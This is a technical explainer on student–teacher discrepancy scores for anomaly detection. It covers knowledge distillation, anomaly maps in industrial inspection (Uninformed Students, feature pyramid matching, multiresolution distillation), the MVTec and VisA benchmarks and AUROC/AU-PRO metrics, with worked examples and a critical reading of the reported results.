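# Student–teacher discrepancy as an out-of-distribution score

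## What is a student–teacher discrepancy score?

A student–teacher discrepancy score measures how unfamiliar an input is by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The teacher network stays fixed, while the student network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on familiar examples only. The score for a new input is the distance between the two networks' outputs. If training went as intended, this distance is small for inputs that resemble the familiar examples and large for the rest. Engineers use such scores to find defective parts on production lines. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, use them to identify situations the program has rarely encountered.

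A classifier that separates good screws from bad ones needs examples of both, but bad screws are scarce, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a screw can go wrong. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023), a paper on fast visual inspection, describes this as a frequent problem in industry, where engineers often have to build a detector before they know what the defects will look like or where they will appear. The detector is therefore trained only on normal data, which here means familiar, anomaly-free examples, not data with a Gaussian distribution. It must later give a score to every new input, including out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the normal data. Anomalies should get higher scores, but training contains no anomalies, so nothing in it pushes their scores up.

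### Copying in order to fail

The student–teacher setup comes from knowledge distillation, which has a different purpose. A very large network, or an average over many networks, is often accurate but takes a lot of computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, so that the small one could serve many users with less computation. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, attributes the term to them. The idea is older, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that one small model can learn what a large ensemble has learned.

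In distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the large network gives to every class, as well as from the right answers. When the large network classifies a handwritten 2, even the tiny probabilities it gives to other digits carry information. It may give one 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. To give these small probabilities more influence on training, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw outputs, called logits, by a "temperature" before converting them into probabilities, and a high temperature flattens the result. They also show that, in the limit of high temperature, this procedure amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided that the logits average zero on each input. Discrepancy scores are also based on a squared difference between two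 networks.

The copying works well, perhaps too well for a detector. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small network with ordinary training made 146. Training the small network to also match the large network's softened outputs reduced its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for copying. The new student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. After the researchers raised one constant in its output layer, it got 98.6% of them right. They chose the size of that increase using the test set, so the 98.6% figure is a little too optimistic.

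That result is useful for anyone who wants a copy that takes less compute to run, but a detector needs the student to differ from the reference on unfamiliar inputs. If the student was never trained on 3s, its output on a 3 should differ from the reference's, so that the 3 gets a high score. The experiment does not prove that a discrepancy score would have missed those 3s, because two networks can agree on the winning digit and still differ in their other outputs. It does show that a copy can stay useful well beyond the examples it was trained on. When the student also matches the reference on anomalies, the failure is called over-generalisation.

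### The recipe

Write g for the reference network and f for the student. Each turns an input x into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights of the student, and leaves those of g alone, so as to minimise

L(f) = the mean of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over the normal data,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared differences, component by component. After training, the score of a new input is the same quantity for that input alone:

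s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

Training the student requires no human labels, because the outputs of g serve as the training targets. For an image, both networks can produce a vector at every position, and s then gives one value per position. These values form an anomaly map, which shows where the anomalies are in the image.

A decision also needs a threshold. The usual method is to set aside some normal examples, score them after training, and place the threshold at, say, the value that 99% of them stay below. The student must not have trained on these examples. Training lowers its errors on the inputs it uses, so a threshold set from them would be too low and would raise false alarms on good parts. With held-out examples, the false alarm rate will be roughly 1%, as long as future normal inputs resemble them. This method does not measure what share of anomalies the detector will catch.

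The recipe doesn't specify where the teacher g comes from. In one large family of methods, g is a network already trained on other data. *Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) started this line of work for industrial inspection. Its teacher learns from patches of ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, and the students then learn to copy the teacher on images of defect-free products. Such a teacher is useful because its outputs already vary with the content of an image patch, so a scratch has a good chance of changing them.

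The other large family, which is a year older, uses a g with random weights that are never trained, so g needs no outside data. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used the mismatch with a random network to reward a game-playing program for reaching unfamiliar situations. In this family, the reference is usually called the "target" instead of the "teacher", the term for a trained reference, and the student is called the "predictor".

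The reference can also be trained on the normal data. Batzner and colleagues do this in part. Alongside a pretrained teacher, they use an autoencoder, here a network that compresses a whole image and reconstructs the teacher's outputs from the compressed version. The autoencoder trains only on normal images, and the student learns to match both its outputs and the teacher's. This does not fit the recipe exactly, because the autoencoder and the student train at the same time and the reference becomes fixed only when training ends. The final score still has the same form.

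### An example small enough to do by hand

Let the input be a single number, let the normal data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and let the reference be g(x) = x². The student is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b. Minimising the mean squared mismatch over [0, 1] gives two conditions, a/2 + b = 1/3 and a/3 + b/2 = 1/4, and their solution is a = 1, b = −1/6. So the best student is f(x) = x − 1/6, and the score is

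s(x) = (x² − x + 1/6)².

At x = 0.5, in the middle of the normal range, the reference outputs 0.25 and the student outputs 0.333, so the score is about 0.007. At x = 3, the reference outputs 9 and the student outputs 2.83, so the score is about 38.

| Input x | Reference x² | Student x − 1/6 | Score s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (normal) | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.007 |
| 1 (edge of the normal range) | 1 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
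| 1.01 (just outside) | 1.020 | 0.843 | 0.031 |
| 3 (far outside) | 9 | 2.833 | 38 |

The score is at most 1/36, or about 0.028, for inputs between 0 and 1, and higher for all inputs outside that range. A threshold at 1/36 therefore separates normal inputs from unfamiliar ones without error, although an input just outside the range scores only slightly above it. A more typical threshold, set so that 95% of normal inputs score below it, would be about 0.020. It would raise false alarms on normal inputs within 0.025 of either end of the range.

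If the student also has a squared term, its best fit is exactly f(x) = x². The mismatch is then zero at 0.5, at 3 and everywhere else, so the detector is useless. The normal data and the reference are the same as before, but the student can now express the reference, and training on data spread over the whole interval forces it to do so. The score therefore reflects novelty only indirectly, through the student's failure to copy the reference, whether or not it could have.

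Burda and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that a sufficiently powerful optimiser might find a predictor that equals the target on every input, such as the target itself. In their experiments, ordinary gradient-based training did not find such a predictor.

In one respect the straight line is a misleading stand-in for a neural network. It fails at x = 3 because no line can equal x². The students in the two founding papers are not so limited. Bergmann and colleagues give each student the same architecture as the teacher, and Burda and colleagues point out that one can choose a target which the predictor is able to express. Such a student could copy perfectly, but the normal data do not force it to. Suppose that there are only three training points, 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the student may be any cubic. Then every function of the form

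f(x) = x² + c·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

has zero error on the training points, whatever the number c. At x = 3 its score is 225c². With c = 0 the student is a perfect copy and the score vanishes; with c = 1 the score is 225. The training data cannot decide between the two, so the outcome rests on the starting weights and on the optimiser. A detector of this kind relies on habits of training, which is a weaker guarantee than a student that lacks the capacity to copy.

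### How researchers test the scores

Most of the evidence on image inspection comes from three public benchmarks. MVTec AD has 5,354 images in 15 categories, ten of objects and five of textures. Its training images are all free of defects, and its test set includes 73 types of defect, such as scratches, dents and contamination. Zou, Jeong and colleagues (2022) released VisA in *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*, after judging that results on MVTec AD were close to the maximum. VisA has 9,621 normal and 1,200 anomalous images of 12 kinds of object, including complex circuit boards and scenes with several loose items in varying positions. MVTec LOCO has 3,644 images in five categories and covers structural and logical anomalies. Structural anomalies are locally strange parts, such as a scratch. In logical anomalies, normal parts occur in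 a forbidden number, place or combination, as in a box of pushpins with one empty compartment.

People made the defects in MVTec AD and VisA by hand to look realistic, so results on these datasets reflect the kinds of damage someone thought to create. *Uninformed Students* and *EfficientAD* came from researchers employed by MVTec Software, the company that also produced MVTec AD and MVTec LOCO.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as one half. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example with x², the straight-line student reaches 1, while the quadratic student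 gets 0.5 because its scores are all zero. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes comparison easy, but it also doesn't show how hard it is to choose a threshold in practice.

AUROC also does not account for how rare anomalies are, and Zou and colleagues warn that it can overstate performance when the data are imbalanced. For example, a detector that catches 95% of defects and raises a false alarm on 1% of good parts would have a high AUROC. But if 100 of 100,000 parts are defective, it flags 95 bad parts and 999 good ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Zou and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches.

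Scoring an anomaly map by counting pixels lets one large defect make up for many small ones. A detector that completely covers a stain of 1,000 pixels but misses a scratch of 10 pixels has found 99% of the defective pixels but only half of the defects. AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, gives each defect region equal weight. At a given threshold, it averages the fraction of each connected defect region that the detector marks, which gives 50% here. Bergmann and colleagues use a version that repeats this at many thresholds until the detector wrongly marks 30% of the defect-free pixels, then takes the area under the resulting curve, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. They stop at 30% because beyond that point so much of each image is marked as defective that even perfect overlap means little. MVTec LOCO needs an adjustment because nobody can say which pixels a missing pushpin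 would have occupied, so a detector gets full credit once it has marked a large enough part of the empty compartment.

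## How does the mismatch with a pretrained teacher become an anomaly map?

To show where a defect is, a detector needs a score for every pixel, so its teacher must output a vector for every pixel. Large networks trained to classify photographs do this badly because they shrink the image, and their later layers produce only a coarse grid of vectors. Batzner and colleagues show that these vectors can also depend on distant parts of the image, so a defect in one corner may raise the scores in another. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann and colleagues therefore built a small teacher whose output at each pixel depends only on a square patch around that pixel.

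### A teacher for small patches

This teacher begins as a student. Bergmann and colleagues took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and distilled it into a network with four or five convolutional layers. In this step the aim was simply a good copy. For a patch of p × p pixels, the ResNet-18 outputs 512 numbers and the small network g outputs 128, which form the patch's descriptor. A temporary decoder D expands the 128 numbers to 512, and training minimises

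‖D(g(patch)) − P(patch)‖²,

where P stands for the ResNet-18. An extra term penalises correlations between the components of the descriptor, so that the 128 numbers don't repeat one another.

The patches are random crops from ImageNet, each covering between 1/16 and 1/256 of its photograph's area. The teacher trains for 50,000 steps with 64 patches per step, or about 3.2 million patches in total. None comes from the images that the detector will later inspect.

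Bergmann and colleagues also tried training a teacher without a pretrained network. It learns from triplets of a patch, a slightly shifted and altered copy of it, and a patch from another photograph. Training pulls the descriptors of the first two patches together and pushes the third patch's descriptor away. This variant is useful when no suitable pretrained network exists.

After this training, a fixed rearrangement of the layers lets the small network process a whole image in one pass. This gives the same result as running the network separately on the patch around every pixel, but takes far less computation. A 256 × 256 pixel image yields 65,536 descriptors, one for each pixel.

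### Training the students

The components of a descriptor can have very different scales. If one component typically varies by 100 and another by 0.1, the same relative error in both costs a million times more in the first, and a student would learn little about the second. Bergmann and colleagues therefore run the teacher over all the normal training images and compute the mean m and the standard deviation d of each component. The students then learn to output

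z = (g(x) − m) / d,

with the division done component by component. A student that always output zero would have an average error of 128 on the training descriptors, one for each component, which gives a yardstick for how well a student has learned. The rescaling also has an effect on anomalies. A component that hardly changes across normal images has a small d, so a defect that does change it produces a large value of z, which the students have had no practice in predicting.

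The M students, three in the experiments on MVTec AD, all have the teacher's architecture, and each starts from its own random weights. The loss of student fᵢ is the average of ‖fᵢ − z‖² over all pixels of the normal images, which applies the method from the previous section at every pixel at once. This loss comes from treating each student's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed width, because maximising the likelihood of the teacher's descriptors is then the same as minimising the squared error.

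### Two scores for every pixel

Write f̄ for the average of the students' outputs at one pixel of a new image. The regression error is the squared distance from this average to the teacher's standardised descriptor:

e = ‖f̄ − z‖².

The predictive variance measures how much the students disagree with one another:

v = (1/M) Σ ‖fᵢ‖² − ‖f̄‖².

The quantity v equals the average squared distance of the students' outputs from their mean, so it doesn't include the teacher's output for the new image. It is used because all students learned the same targets on normal patches and should agree there, while on unfamiliar patches their different starting weights can lead to different outputs.

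The formula for v adapts one that Kendall and Gal used to measure the uncertainty of a network's predictions in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Their formula also has a term for noise in the data. Bergmann and colleagues leave this term out because they assume the noise is the same everywhere, so it would add the same constant to every pixel. Kendall and Gal also obtained their varying predictions differently, by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

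Either score can catch an anomaly that the other misses. If the teacher outputs 2 and all three students output 1, then v is zero but e is 1. If the teacher outputs 1 and the students output 0, 1 and 2, their average equals the teacher's output, so e is zero, but v is 0.67. When every student matches the teacher on a defect, both scores are zero, and adding more students of the same kind would not help.

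A short calculation shows how the two scores relate to the score of a single student. For any set of students,

(1/M) Σ ‖fᵢ − z‖² = e + v.

Simply adding e and v would give the average of the students' individual scores. Bergmann and colleagues instead change the relative weights of e and v before adding them.

### One pixel in numbers

Suppose that a descriptor has a single component and that there are three students. The teacher's values below are already standardised.

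| Pixel | Teacher | Students | e | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Anomalous | 2.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1 | 0.167 |

On the anomalous pixel, the students average 1.0 where the teacher outputs 2.0, and they are also further apart than on the normal pixel. The raw sum would be 1.167, and the variance would contribute only a seventh of it. But e and v have different typical sizes, and whether 0.167 is a lot depends on how large v usually is on good products. Bergmann and colleagues measure this on validation images, which are normal images that the students didn't train on. They subtract the mean of each score over these images and divide by its standard deviation:

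score = (e − mean of e) / (standard deviation of e) + (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v).

Suppose e has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the validation images, while v has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The normal pixel then scores −1 − 0.67 = −1.67. The anomalous pixel scores 19 + 31.3 = 50.3, and the variance now contributes more than half of the total. A negative score only means the pixel is more ordinary than the average validation pixel.

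Means and standard deviations are sensitive to outliers. If glare on a few validation images produces very large errors, the standard deviation of e rises, and the same defect then gets a lower normalized score. Batzner and colleagues faced this problem when they added together two anomaly maps, one from a student and teacher and one from a student and an autoencoder. They instead scaled each map using two quantiles of its validation scores, the values below which chosen percentages of those scores lie. With the smaller version of their detector, this raised the average image-level AUROC over three benchmarks from 94.7% to 95.4%, and the exact choice of quantiles made little difference.

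### Is the variance worth its cost?

Bergmann and colleagues report results only for the sum of the two scores, so their experiments can't show how much the variance adds. Two later detectors leave it out. Bergmann and Sattlegger (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in 3D Point Clouds using Deep Geometric Descriptors*, applied the method to 3D scans of products. They kept the standardised descriptors and the squared-error loss, but trained a single student and scored each point by the regression error alone. Their detector reached an AU-PRO of 0.833 on a benchmark where the best earlier method reached 0.583. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) also relies on one student and the regression error. Both methods changed other things too, so neither isolates the effect of the variance, but they show that good results don't require an ensemble.

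An ensemble also takes a lot of time and memory to run. Three students and a teacher at three patch sizes make twelve networks. Each has only 1.6 to 2.7 million adjustable weights, but Batzner and colleagues found that running one of them took longer and needed more memory than running a 31-million-weight network of another design. This is because the ensemble's networks keep the image at full resolution throughout. The whole method needed 75 milliseconds per image on their graphics card, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the smaller version of EfficientAD.

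Multiple students may work better if they differ in more than their random initialization. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) trains one student as an encoder and another as a decoder. The decoder does well on industrial defects but less well when the anomalies are whole objects of another class, and the two students together perform best.

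### How large should a patch be?

The patch is the receptive field of a descriptor, and its side length p limits which defects the map can show. A defect of 10 × 10 pixels fills 35% of the patch when p = 17, 9% when p = 33, and only 2% when p = 65. In the largest patch, nearly everything that influences the descriptor is normal, so the students can predict it fairly well and the score stays low. Large patches also blur the map. When p = 65, a defect can affect scores up to 32 pixels away, so even a correct alarm may cover far more than the defect.

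Small patches have the opposite weakness. Bergmann and colleagues show a capsule from MVTec AD whose printed lettering is missing. A patch 17 pixels wide inside the blank area contains only smooth capsule surface, which is normal elsewhere on the same capsule. The defect is visible only in a patch large enough to also include something that shows print should be there. In their pictures, the smallest patches outline a thin scratch well but have trouble with the missing lettering. Larger patches map the lettering better and the scratch worse.

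Bergmann and colleagues train a separate teacher and a separate set of students for each patch size instead of shrinking the image, which would also let a small patch cover more of the product but would lower the map's resolution. They standardise the scores of each set as above and average the three maps pixel by pixel. The maps need no resizing because they are all the size of the input image. Other methods get several scales from the layers of one network. A decision about the whole image requires a single number, for which Batzner and colleagues use the map's maximum.

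The table gives the AU-PRO for five of the 15 categories of MVTec AD, along with the mean of all 15.

| Category | p = 17 | p = 33 | p = 65 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.725 | 0.911 |
| Capsule | 0.935 | 0.963 | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| Cable | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Bottle | 0.814 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| Transistor | 0.540 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.666 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.866 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

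The combined map has the best mean, but it leads the 33-pixel patches by only 0.014 and needs three times as many networks. In eight of the 15 categories, a single patch size beats the combination. Picking the best size for each category would give a mean of 0.921, but that requires a set of known defects to test on. Averaging gets close to the same result without one.

Transistors have the lowest AU-PRO at patch sizes of 17 and 33 pixels and in the combined map, and at 65 pixels only carpet is lower. Their score rises steadily with patch size, as it does for cables, so many of these defects probably show only in a wider context. Even at 65 pixels, the students do slightly worse than a plain autoencoder trained on the same descriptors, which gets 0.728. The transistor score is also less certain than most, because *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021)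 lists only 44 defect regions for the category, so each accounts for more than 2% of the average. Patch-based scores are known to often miss logical anomalies. Bergmann (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection*, found that existing methods did poorly on such defects, and extended the student–teacher method with a branch that takes in the whole image.

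### How strong was the evidence?

These are historical results. When Batzner and colleagues reran the method in 2023, it reached an image-level AUROC of 93.2% on MVTec AD, and the larger version of their own detector reached 99.1%. The original comparisons are still useful for judging what the students add to the teacher's descriptors.

The simplest alternative is to store descriptors from normal images and score each new descriptor by its distance to the nearest stored one. On MVTec AD with patches of 65 pixels, this nearest-neighbour method had an AU-PRO of 0.640, compared with 0.857 for the students. Bergmann and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited capacity of simple methods. But they let the nearest-neighbour method store only 5,000 descriptors per category. The 213 training images of transistors alone contain about 14 million, so it stored about one in 2,800. The autoencoder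 is a fairer comparison because it trained on all available descriptors, and its mean AU-PRO was 0.790. Much of the students' lead over nearest neighbour may therefore come from the amount of data.

The published table also seems to contain a mistake. For nearest neighbour and two other baselines, it gives the same values for carpet as for zipper, to three decimals. But even a perfect zipper score would raise the nearest-neighbour mean by only 0.033, so the ranking would not change.

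Bergmann and colleagues ran another test in which the nearest-neighbour method could store the whole training set. They trained five students on a single class of images, such as the digit 0, and treated the other nine classes as anomalies. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the students had a mean AUROC of 0.9935, compared with 0.9753 for nearest neighbour. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.8196 and 0.8189, and nearest neighbour did better in six of the ten classes.

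The researchers tried four ways of training the teacher, and 0.8196 is the best of the four results. The other three scored between 0.794 and 0.804, all below nearest neighbour. The teacher trained only on triplets was the weakest on CIFAR-10, although it tied for first place on MNIST. The choice of teacher changed the CIFAR-10 score by up to 0.026, while replacing a lookup of stored descriptors with five trained students raised it by 0.0007.

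## How are mismatches from several layers combined?

Bergmann and colleagues covered defects of different sizes by training a separate teacher and set of students for each patch size. Training one student to match several layers of a single teacher takes less computation, and it can also cover different sizes because successive layers of a deep network respond to increasingly large patches. Each matched layer yields an anomaly map. The detector then merges these maps into one, and the merging rule affects which anomalies it finds.

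### What different layers encode

ResNet-18, the image classifier from the previous section, has five blocks of layers. The first is a single convolution. The table describes the other four for a 256 × 256 pixel image, with figures calculated from the network's design.

| Block | Grid of vectors | Numbers per vector | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 × 64 | 64 | 43 pixels |
| 3 | 32 × 32 | 128 | 99 pixels |
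| 4 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 211 pixels |
| 5 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 435 pixels |

Vectors from the early blocks encode edges, colours and textures at high resolution, while those from the later blocks encode context, including what kind of object is in view, on a coarse grid. In block 5, each vector corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel area, and its receptive field is wider than the image.

A novelty may therefore show in only one of these layers. A thin scratch on a metal nut changes a few edges, which block 2 should detect. It may barely change the features in block 5, because the network learned its late features to classify photographs, and a scratch doesn't change what the object is. A cable in the wrong slot has normal edges and colours, so only a layer whose receptive field includes the neighbouring cables can detect the mistake. Salehi, Sadjadi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multiresolution Knowledge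 Distillation for Anomaly Detection* that matching only the last layer is especially unsuitable for subtle defects, since these share nearly all their high-level content with normal images.

### Feature pyramid matching

*Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Han et al., 2021) presents the simplest version of the idea. The teacher is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so there is no need to build a special small teacher first. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights, and it learns to match the outputs of the teacher's blocks 2, 3 and 4 on normal images.

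Write t for the teacher's vector at one position of one block, and s for the student's vector at the same place. Wang and colleagues divide each vector by its own length, which gives unit vectors t̂ = t/‖t‖ and ŝ = s/‖s‖. The mismatch at that position is

d = ½‖t̂ − ŝ‖².

The loss for a block is the average of d over its positions, and the total loss is the unweighted sum of the three block losses. Because of the averaging, the 4,096 positions of block 2 together count no more than the 256 positions of block 4. The student trains on 80% of the normal images for 100 passes, and the researchers keep the version with the lowest mismatch on the remaining 20%.

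For a new image, the three blocks produce mismatch grids of 64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 values. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values, enlarges all three to 256 × 256. This adds no detail, so the map from block 4 remains blurry. The detector multiplies the three maps pixel by pixel and uses the largest value in the result as the score of the whole image.

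On MVTec AD, Wang and colleagues report an image-level AUROC of 0.955 and an AU-PRO of 0.921 for feature pyramid matching. They list an AU-PRO of 0.857 for the older method of Bergmann and colleagues, but that is the score for the version that uses only 65-pixel patches. The version that combines three patch sizes scored 0.914, so the lead over it is only 0.007. Even that lead is uncertain, because Cai, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *A Discrepancy Aware Framework for Robust Anomaly Detection*, reran feature pyramid matching with unofficial code and got nearly the same image-level AUROC, 0.950, but an AU-PRO of only 0.868.

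The saving in computation is much clearer. Cai and colleagues report that feature pyramid matching uses 3.7 billion operations per image and processes 159 images per second, while the older method uses 1,948 billion operations and processes about five images per second.

Transistors are still the hardest category. Their AU-PRO of 0.695 is no better than what the older method achieved with 65-pixel patches, so receptive fields of up to 211 pixels have barely helped here.

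### Angle or distance?

Dividing by length turns the squared distance into a measure of angle. Expanding the square gives

½‖t̂ − ŝ‖² = ½(t̂·t̂ − 2 t̂·ŝ + ŝ·ŝ) = ½(1 − 2 t̂·ŝ + 1) = 1 − t̂·ŝ.

For unit vectors, t̂·ŝ is the cosine of the angle between them, so d equals one minus the cosine. If t̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and ŝ = (1, 0), their difference is (−0.4, 0.8), which has a squared length of 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. The cosine is 0.6, and 1 − 0.6 is also 0.4.

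ResNet blocks end with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two of their output vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. This keeps d between 0 and 1, although in general it could be as large as 2. The range is the same for every block, however large its raw outputs are, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

The drawback is that d does not depend on how strongly a layer responds. If the teacher outputs (3, 4) and the student outputs (6, 8), the squared distance between them is 25, but d is zero because the vectors point in the same direction. As a result, d could miss a defect that makes a texture fainter without changing its pattern. Very short vectors cause the opposite problem. If the teacher outputs (0.01, 0) and the student outputs (0, 0.01), the squared distance is only 0.0002, but d takes its maximum value of 1. Tiny errors in parts of an image where the features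 are weak may then look like anomalies.

### Matching length as well as direction

Salehi and colleagues keep both kinds of information. Their teacher is VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and they match the outputs of its last four pooling layers, which are the points where the network shrinks its grid. The loss has a value term and a direction term:

L = L_val + λ L_dir.

L_val adds up the mean squared differences between the two networks' activations at the four matched layers. L_dir adds up one minus the cosine of the angle between the activations at each of those layers. The two terms can start at very different scales, so the researchers measure both on the untrained student and choose λ to make the scales match. The detector uses the same L to score a new image.

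They justify the direction term with an example. Suppose the teacher's activations are (0, 1, 0), one student's are (0, 0, 1) and another's are (0, 2.41, 0). Both students have a squared distance of 2 from the teacher. The teacher and the second student would activate a neuron in the next layer that takes only the second component as input, but the first student would leave it at zero. Unlike the squared distance, L_dir distinguishes the two students, with a value of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

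In the appendix of the preprint, Salehi and colleagues give the mean AUROC for each term alone and for both together.

| Loss and score | MVTec AD | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| Value only | 0.888 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.877 | 0.872 |

Combining the value and direction terms doesn't give the best result on either dataset, although the preprint claims it does. The combination comes close to the better term on both, which is useful when the type of anomaly isn't known in advance. On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are whole objects of other classes, the value term adds nothing. On MVTec AD, where most are small defects, the direction term lowers the result. The gap between the two terms is widest on metal grids, where direction alone scores 0.501 (chance) and value alone scores 0.823, and on screws, where they score 0.635 and 0.923.

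Angles can work for small defects, since Wang and colleagues use nothing else and reach 0.955. They compute one angle for every position, whereas Salehi and colleagues flatten a whole layer into one vector and compute a single angle. Suppose that all the vectors in a layer have the same length, and that student and teacher agree at 99% of the positions and are at right angles at the other 1%. The mismatch of the whole layer is then only 0.01. Computed position by position, the mismatch reaches 1 inside the defect, so the maximum of the map detects it. The value term of Salehi and colleagues also averages over the whole layer, so both parts of their image score dilute small defects. They also shrink the images to 128 × 128 pixels, which may account for some of the difference.

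Salehi and colleagues also make the student smaller than the teacher, because they expect surplus filters to pick up features that normal and anomalous images share. With a student as large as the teacher, the mean AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.877 to 0.856, and for screws from 0.833 to 0.658. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.003. Wang and colleagues instead gave the student and teacher identical architectures, to lose as little information as possible in the copying.

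The student also has no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its outputs. If all normal images show nearly the same screw, the teacher's activations hardly vary, and a student with biases could match them by producing one constant output for every input, which Salehi and colleagues call harmful. Such a student might still detect anomalies, because they move the teacher's output away from the constant. But it could not follow the variation among normal images, so ordinary differences between them would add to the score.

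### Finding the defect with gradients

Salehi and colleagues reduce each layer to a single number, so their score does not come with an anomaly map. To locate a defect, they compute the gradient of L with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. They then blur the result and apply a morphological opening, a filter that removes small highlighted spots while roughly preserving the shape of larger regions. This takes one backward pass through the student, and the map has the same resolution as the input, so it does not need to be enlarged.

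A gradient shows only indirectly where the anomaly is, since it depends on how sensitive the networks are to a pixel as well as on how strange the pixel is. On MVTec AD, the raw gradients had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.862, and filtering raised this to 0.905 (0.907 in the class-by-class results). Averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of the image did slightly better before filtering, at 0.870, but no better after it. Wang and colleagues report a pixel-level AUROC of 0.970 with their direct comparison at each position.

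### Do several layers work better than one?

Both papers test this by training students on different sets of layers. Wang and colleagues give these averages for MVTec AD:

| Blocks matched | Image-level AUROC | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.504 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.849 | 0.886 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.949 | 0.886 |

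Block 5, the last block, does badly on its own, particularly at localisation, as one would expect from an 8 × 8 grid. Block 4 is the best single block for deciding whether an image contains a defect, and block 3 is the best for marking where it is. Matching three blocks adds 0.021 to the AUROC of block 4 and 0.024 to the AU-PRO of block 3. Most of the improvement over block 5 therefore comes from choosing a better layer, not from combining layers.

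Adding layers can also lower the scores. Blocks 2 and 3 together score lower than block 3 alone on both measures, and adding block 5 to the best combination lowers its AU-PRO by 0.035. Each row of the table has its own student and its own merged map, so the experiment cannot show whether the drop comes from training or from merging. As with patch sizes, choosing the best layers this way requires known defects to test on.

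In experiments by Salehi and colleagues, mean AUROC rises with each added layer. On MVTec AD, it is 0.792 with the last pooling layer, 0.830 with the last two and 0.877 with the last four. On MNIST, it is 0.953 with one layer, 0.977 with two and 0.987 with three. All these sets include the last layer, so we can't tell from these results how well an earlier layer would do by itself.

The effect of adding earlier layers varies widely between products. Using four layers instead of the last one alone raises the score from 0.489 to 0.780 for grids and from 0.594 to 0.833 for screws. For images of 128 × 128 pixels, the last pooling layer of VGG-16 has only 4 × 4 positions, which probably explains why it misses a bent wire or a damaged thread. Adding the earlier layers lowers the scores for metal nuts and transistors by about 0.02.

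### Sum, product or maximum?

Salehi and colleagues add the mismatches from their layers, while Wang and colleagues multiply the mismatch maps from theirs. A detector could also take the highest value across layers at each pixel. The table compares these rules on four invented pixels, each with values from three layers.

| Pixel | Mismatch at each level | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
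| Normal | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.000125 | 0.05 |
| High at one level | 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Raised at all levels | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| High at two, near zero at one | 0.4, 0.4, 0.0005 | 0.80 | 0.00008 | 0.4 |

If one pixel has three levels at four times their normal value and another has a single level at eight times its normal value, the sum scores the first pixel slightly higher, while the maximum scores the second higher. The product gives more weight to agreement between levels. It multiplies the first pixel's score by 64 and the second's by eight, so the first scores eight times as high.

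The last pixel in the table shows the danger of using the product. Two of its levels are far above normal and it has the highest sum, but its product is lower than the normal pixel's because the third level is near zero. This conflicts with the reason for matching several layers, which is that an anomaly may show in only one of them. The product can still detect such an anomaly if the other levels stay near their usual values. It fails when the student happens to match the teacher unusually well at one level, for example on a blank patch where a part is missing.

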